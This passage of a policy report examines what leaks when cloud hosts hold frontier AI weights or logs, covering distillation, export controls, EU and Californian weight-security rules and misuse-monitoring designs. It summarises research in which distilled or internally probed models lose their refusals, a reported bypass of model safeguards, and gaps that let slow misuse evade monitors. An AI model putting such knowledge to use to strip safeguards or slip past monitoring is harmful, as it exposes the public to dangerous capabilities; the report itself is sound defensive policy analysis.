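A leak to a host would endanger the public mainly if it helped someone use a dangerous ability without safeguards. Copied weights carry the greatest risk because they contain everything the model can do, including what it normally refuses to do. Logged outputs contain less, but a model trained on them can lack the original's safeguards. US export law has no general control on weights, and the European and Californian rules place duties on developers. Governments also want hosts to monitor for misuse, which gives hosts more data that a competitor could exploit.

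### What each channel passes on

Developers train their models to refuse to help with tasks such as making a biological weapon. This training usually leaves the relevant knowledge in the model, so someone who copies the weights also gets the abilities that the refusals were meant to block. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites research in which people with access to a model's internal calculations weakened its refusals without retraining it.

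A thief who has the weights also escapes the safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers and staff who close suspicious accounts. The developer can't repair or withdraw the stolen copy if it later finds a flaw.

A log contains only what the model produced, so if customers asked 1,000 questions about a dangerous pathogen and the model refused them all, the log would hold only 1,000 refusals. But refusals only partly prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, because research suggests that a weaker model can regain some harmful ability by learning from a stronger model's permitted answers.

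Outputs can also carry traits that nobody can see in the text. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios* describes subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's altered behaviour from data unrelated to it. In the original experiments, the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. If a host trains its own base model, that model would therefore probably inherit little from a tenant's model in this way.

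| Channel | Abilities it passes on | Abilities the model refuses to use | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | All of them | Included | Nothing to the copy itself |
| Logged outputs | Those that customers' requests brought out | Mostly absent, though a student may regain some | Cut off further outputs, but not the student |
| Know-how | None directly, but it can improve every model the host builds | Depend on how the host trains its models | Very little |
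| Telemetry | None directly | None | Restrict further measurements |

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) similarly lists model theft and "capability reconstruction" as separate risks, with weaponisation as a possible result. This report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, studies outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, but a host can have at least as much access.

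### Do distilled models lose their teacher's safeguards?

Several experiments suggest that a student model learns its teacher's skills more readily than its caution. In *DART* (2026), researchers trained a student to judge when a question calls for treating demographic groups differently. The student learned to reason about such cases but didn't acquire the constraints that kept its teacher's answers safe. The researchers hypothesise that distillation passes on explicit knowledge of a task but loses unstated rules of behaviour.

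Distillation can also weaken safeguards that the student model already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled only harmless tasks into students that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Students from several model families improved at the tasks but became more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text and formatting around each training example, made this effect worse.

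Teaching the student to refuse doesn't necessarily help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained other models on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them harder to trick in several languages, but the students became easier to trick. One proposed explanation is that a refusal results from a chain of reasoning the student never sees, so it copies only the wording. Another is that distillation magnifies small flaws in the teacher, since attempts to trick o1-mini itself succeeded 3.1% of the time.

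The study of prompt templates adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of retraining whole models, and it relied on automated judges to decide which answers were harmful. Its researchers expect full retraining to cause similar damage, but perhaps to a different degree. The damage can be repaired in at least some cases. After *DART* audited and repaired its student model, the student's answers were less toxic than those of the starting model, and its accuracy had risen from 39% to 69%.

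Together, the experiments show that whoever trains a student has to rebuild its safeguards. Google or Amazon would almost certainly do so before selling a model to the public. They might take less care with a model meant only for their own engineers, and an employee who trained a student on stolen logs might not rebuild them at all.

### Is a leak to a large cloud company proliferation?

Proliferation usually means that a dangerous ability reaches people who couldn't otherwise use it. A leak to Google hardly counts by this definition, because Google already builds models about as capable as those it hosts. It also employs a large security team and answers to regulators in many countries. Google holds its tenants' weights lawfully, so misusing them wouldn't necessarily spread them further. If a host secretly trained its coding assistant on a tenant's logs, it would do a lot of commercial harm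 to the tenant but very little harm to the public.

How much the leak adds also depends on what anyone can already download. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from June 2026, says that some open models are approaching the best closed ones in tests of hacking ability, though closed models still lead in the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit software. A leaked model weaker than the best open one would give criminals little they don't already have. A leak of a new model that its developer offers only to vetted customers could give them more.

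The argument is weakest if it assumes that the leak stops at the host. An unauthorised copy would be harder to protect than an authorised one, because the people who made it would have to hide it from their own company's security staff. Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance of stealing the authorised copy in a given year and a 5% chance of stealing the hidden one. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two thefts as independent. The chance that they steal at least one copy is

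1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%

which is more than three times the risk from the authorised copy alone. A criminal group that stole the hidden copy would have a model with no working safeguards, and the developer might not even know that the copy had existed.

A host could also move the weights to a data centre in another country, where different people guard the machines and a different government has power over them. Large hosts run data centres worldwide, and American policy encourages some of this expansion. In July 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) relaxed a range of export controls for the United Arab Emirates but kept licence requirements for advanced chips, with some exceptions. Such a licence gives the US government influence over the hardware, but doesn't by itself track which models run on it.

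A state could demand the weights from the host. The developer might refuse such a demand or challenge it in court, but the government could pressure the host instead. RUSI's commentary says of government access to unreleased models that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". The Commerce order that prompted the remark cut off access to two models but didn't demand any weights, so it shows how quickly a government can act but isn't an example of a forced handover.

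In the last route, a host would distill a tenant's model and publish the student's weights. Anyone could then download them, remove whatever safeguards the host had added and run the model in private. Google and Microsoft already publish the weights of some of their smaller models. A published student would probably be weaker than its teacher, but nobody could withdraw it. This seems the most likely of the four routes, since companies routinely release open models. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably do the most damage.

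### The withdrawn US control on weights

The US has never enforced a general export control on model weights. It came closest in January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer doesn't publish. According to a summary on JD Supra, the control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and applied to exports worldwide.

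The rule would have affected hosts as well as developers. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* gave cloud companies a new warning sign: a request for computing services to help train a covered model for a company headquartered in certain countries.

In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for model weights from the US control list. If a host now moved a developer's weights from Virginia to a data centre in an allied country, no entry on that list would specifically require a licence for the weights.

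Restrictions on model weights may survive as conditions on chip exports. A January 2026 rule on selling certain advanced chips to China requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* says the conditions also limit transfers of weights.

### The June 2026 order against two Claude models

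The Commerce Department can also restrict a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

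On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order four days later, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The order had lasted 18 days.

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. One of its two legal grounds allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

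The dispute was over whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. But in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

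Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to weights probably is a release of technology, while sending a prompt and getting an answer probably isn't. For a host, one foreign engineer who can open the weight files could therefore raise a more serious export question than a million foreign customers. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the order could require licences for foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure, whether they work in the United States or abroad.

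Commerce could have replied that distillation makes access equivalent to release, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing. With enough effort, an engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export. The distillation argument would be stronger against a host that kept a month of a model's answers in a foreign data centre, but no court appears to have considered such a case.

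The order's withdrawal left these questions open. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models it covered. For now, a developer has to plan for the possibility that a letter will suddenly restrict where its hosts may run a model and which of their staff may work on it.

### Duties on data centres abroad

The rule that ended the control on weights also tightened the controls on chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

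The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The count covers a single data centre or several linked ones, so a host cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large customer between linked centres.

The rule also covers a data centre that starts to serve such a customer after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already serving one when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though exporters supplying American-owned companies there can avoid these requirements by filing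 reports.

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting the chips remotely. It could also slow the spread of a stolen model, because a Chinese company that obtained a large model's weights would find it harder to rent enough foreign chips to run the model for many users. But the rule concerns who uses the chips. It doesn't require a host to protect a tenant's weights, and it wouldn't stop the host from copying them.

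The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress in late July. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power. The November rule partly avoids the problem by attaching its conditions to the chips, which BIS already controls.

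### Weight security in the EU and California

The EU and California regulate the security of weights more directly, but their rules apply to developers, not hosts. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory agrees to define which attackers its security should stop, including insiders, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

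Signatories then have to protect their unpublished weights with specific measures or with alternatives that achieve the same aims. Several of these measures affect hosting:

- The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only for legitimate use, in memory that doesn't keep them permanently.
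- It uses confidential computing "as appropriate".
- Only necessary staff may enter the data centres, and someone regularly inspects them for unauthorised people or devices.
- Employees and contractors who could obtain access to the weights undergo background checks.

A developer that rents machines can't do all of this alone. For example, it needs the host to admit inspectors and report where copies of the model exist. The code doesn't make clear whether a host's technicians count as the developer's contractors, so the background checks might not cover them. The developer must also describe its security to the EU's AI Office, which gives the regulator some chance to ask about its hosts.

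The code exempts a model from these security measures if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for preventing catastrophes, because protecting the weaker model wouldn't keep its abilities from criminals. But it doesn't help the developer against a competitor that wants the weaker model's particular strengths.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. According to AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". "External" is broad enough to include a cloud host. But the law lets the developer choose the safeguards and remove trade secrets and security details from the published version.

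Under SB 53, a developer must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, normally within 15 days of discovering it. If a host quietly copied a model and nobody got hurt, the developer wouldn't have to tell the state, even though an early warning might prevent harm later.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it imposes larger duties only on those that, together with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year. The operation count includes a model's original training and later fine-tuning. The law doesn't mention the computation used to train a teacher model, so a model distilled from that teacher could have strong abilities and still fall below the threshold.

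Developers can pass some of these duties on through contracts. Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Its separate framework for complying with SB 53 also covers how it protects weights. The vendor requirements should make theft by outsiders less likely, but a general security audit wouldn't necessarily reveal whether a vendor had studied a model it hosts.

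### Why governments want hosts to watch

Governments and researchers have good reasons to seek cloud and compute providers' help in preventing misuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, argues that compute providers should secure AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. The NSA, CISA and FBI call for cloud platforms to share signals of suspicious activity in their joint advisory on distillation.

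Someone planning a cyberattack might spread requests across several models, or open a new account on another cloud after a developer closes the old one. Unlike the developer, the host knows who paid for each account and may notice that one company controls several.

But to do this work, the host needs information that a competitor would also value. A data centre applying the November rule has to know who ultimately owns its customers and how much computing power each one uses. Someone or something has to read conversations to find the dangerous ones. A stored record of all conversations would help an investigator connect requests made weeks apart, but it would also make good training data for a rival model. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it required hosts to keep 30 days of Fable's conversations.

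The conflict is less severe when the host monitors the developer than when it monitors the developer's customers. To find out whether a developer is secretly training a huge model, a regulator needs chip counts, dates and perhaps power readings. Heim and colleagues focus on this kind of non-confidential information, most of which hosts already have. None of it includes the model's answers. Detecting a customer who wants help with a weapon is much more intrusive.

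### Ways to monitor with less leakage

| Method | What it can catch | What the host could still exploit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Bulk collection of answers; linked accounts; large training runs | Customer numbers and usage trends | Misses dangerous requests in ordinary-looking traffic |
| Short retention | Recent misuse | Any text it copies before deletion | Misses slow campaigns |
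| Classifiers run by the developer | Dangerous requests, including new kinds if the developer updates the classifier | Very little text, if the classifier runs in an enclave | The developer monitors its own service |
| Shared warnings without transcripts | Customers who move between services | The names of some of the developer's customers | A false alarm can follow an innocent customer |

Metadata is data about a request, such as its time, length, account and network address, but not its text. It works well for detecting distillers, partly because they send an unusual volume of requests. It would probably miss someone who asked three questions about a pathogen and otherwise used the model normally. Because metadata reveals usage trends, the host should keep it from the staff who plan its own models.

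Deleting logs sooner protects mainly against later theft. At 10 million requests a day, cutting retention from 30 days to three would still leave 30 million exchanges in the log, almost twice as many as Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese distillers. A host that wanted the text could also copy it every day before deleting it.

A shorter log makes slow misuse harder to find. If someone sends two related requests a day for a month, a 30-day log contains all 60, but a three-day log never contains more than six. The monitoring system could instead keep a risk score for each account and delete the conversations. An account's score would rise with each suspicious request, and a list of scores would be almost useless for training a model. But a reviewer couldn't check whether the early requests had really been suspicious.

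A developer's own classifier could shrink the log much further. If it flagged one request in 1,000 and stored only those, it would keep 10,000 of the 10 million daily requests, or 300,000 over 30 days. If ten requests a day were malicious and the classifier caught nine, reviewers would read about 1,100 flagged requests for each malicious one.

This small log of flagged conversations would need strong protection, because it would concentrate discussions of weapons and hacking, including any answers the model should have refused to give. The developer and the host could split the decryption key so that neither could read a conversation alone. Reviewers would then need both companies' cooperation, which would slow their response to an urgent threat.

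Developer-run monitoring also removes an independent check. A developer might set its classifier to flag too few requests because false alarms annoy customers. If the classifier runs in an enclave, attestation can show an auditor that the approved version is in use. The auditor can test that version with sample requests, without reading customers' conversations.

Companies can share warnings without sharing transcripts. A host might tell a developer that a closed account has reappeared under a new name, or pass on a network address linked to earlier attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced plans in 2026 to extend its information sharing beyond its members, according to Anthropic. Each warning would reveal a little about a developer's customers to competitors, but nothing that could help train a model to write better code.

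The right combination depends on who handles the text. On a rented cluster, the developer sees every conversation and can look for misuse itself, so the host needs only metadata. On a managed service that uses enclaves, the developer can supply the classifier and the host can store just the flagged conversations in encrypted form. Without enclaves, the developer has to rely on short retention, separate staff and audits to keep readable text away from the host's model builders.
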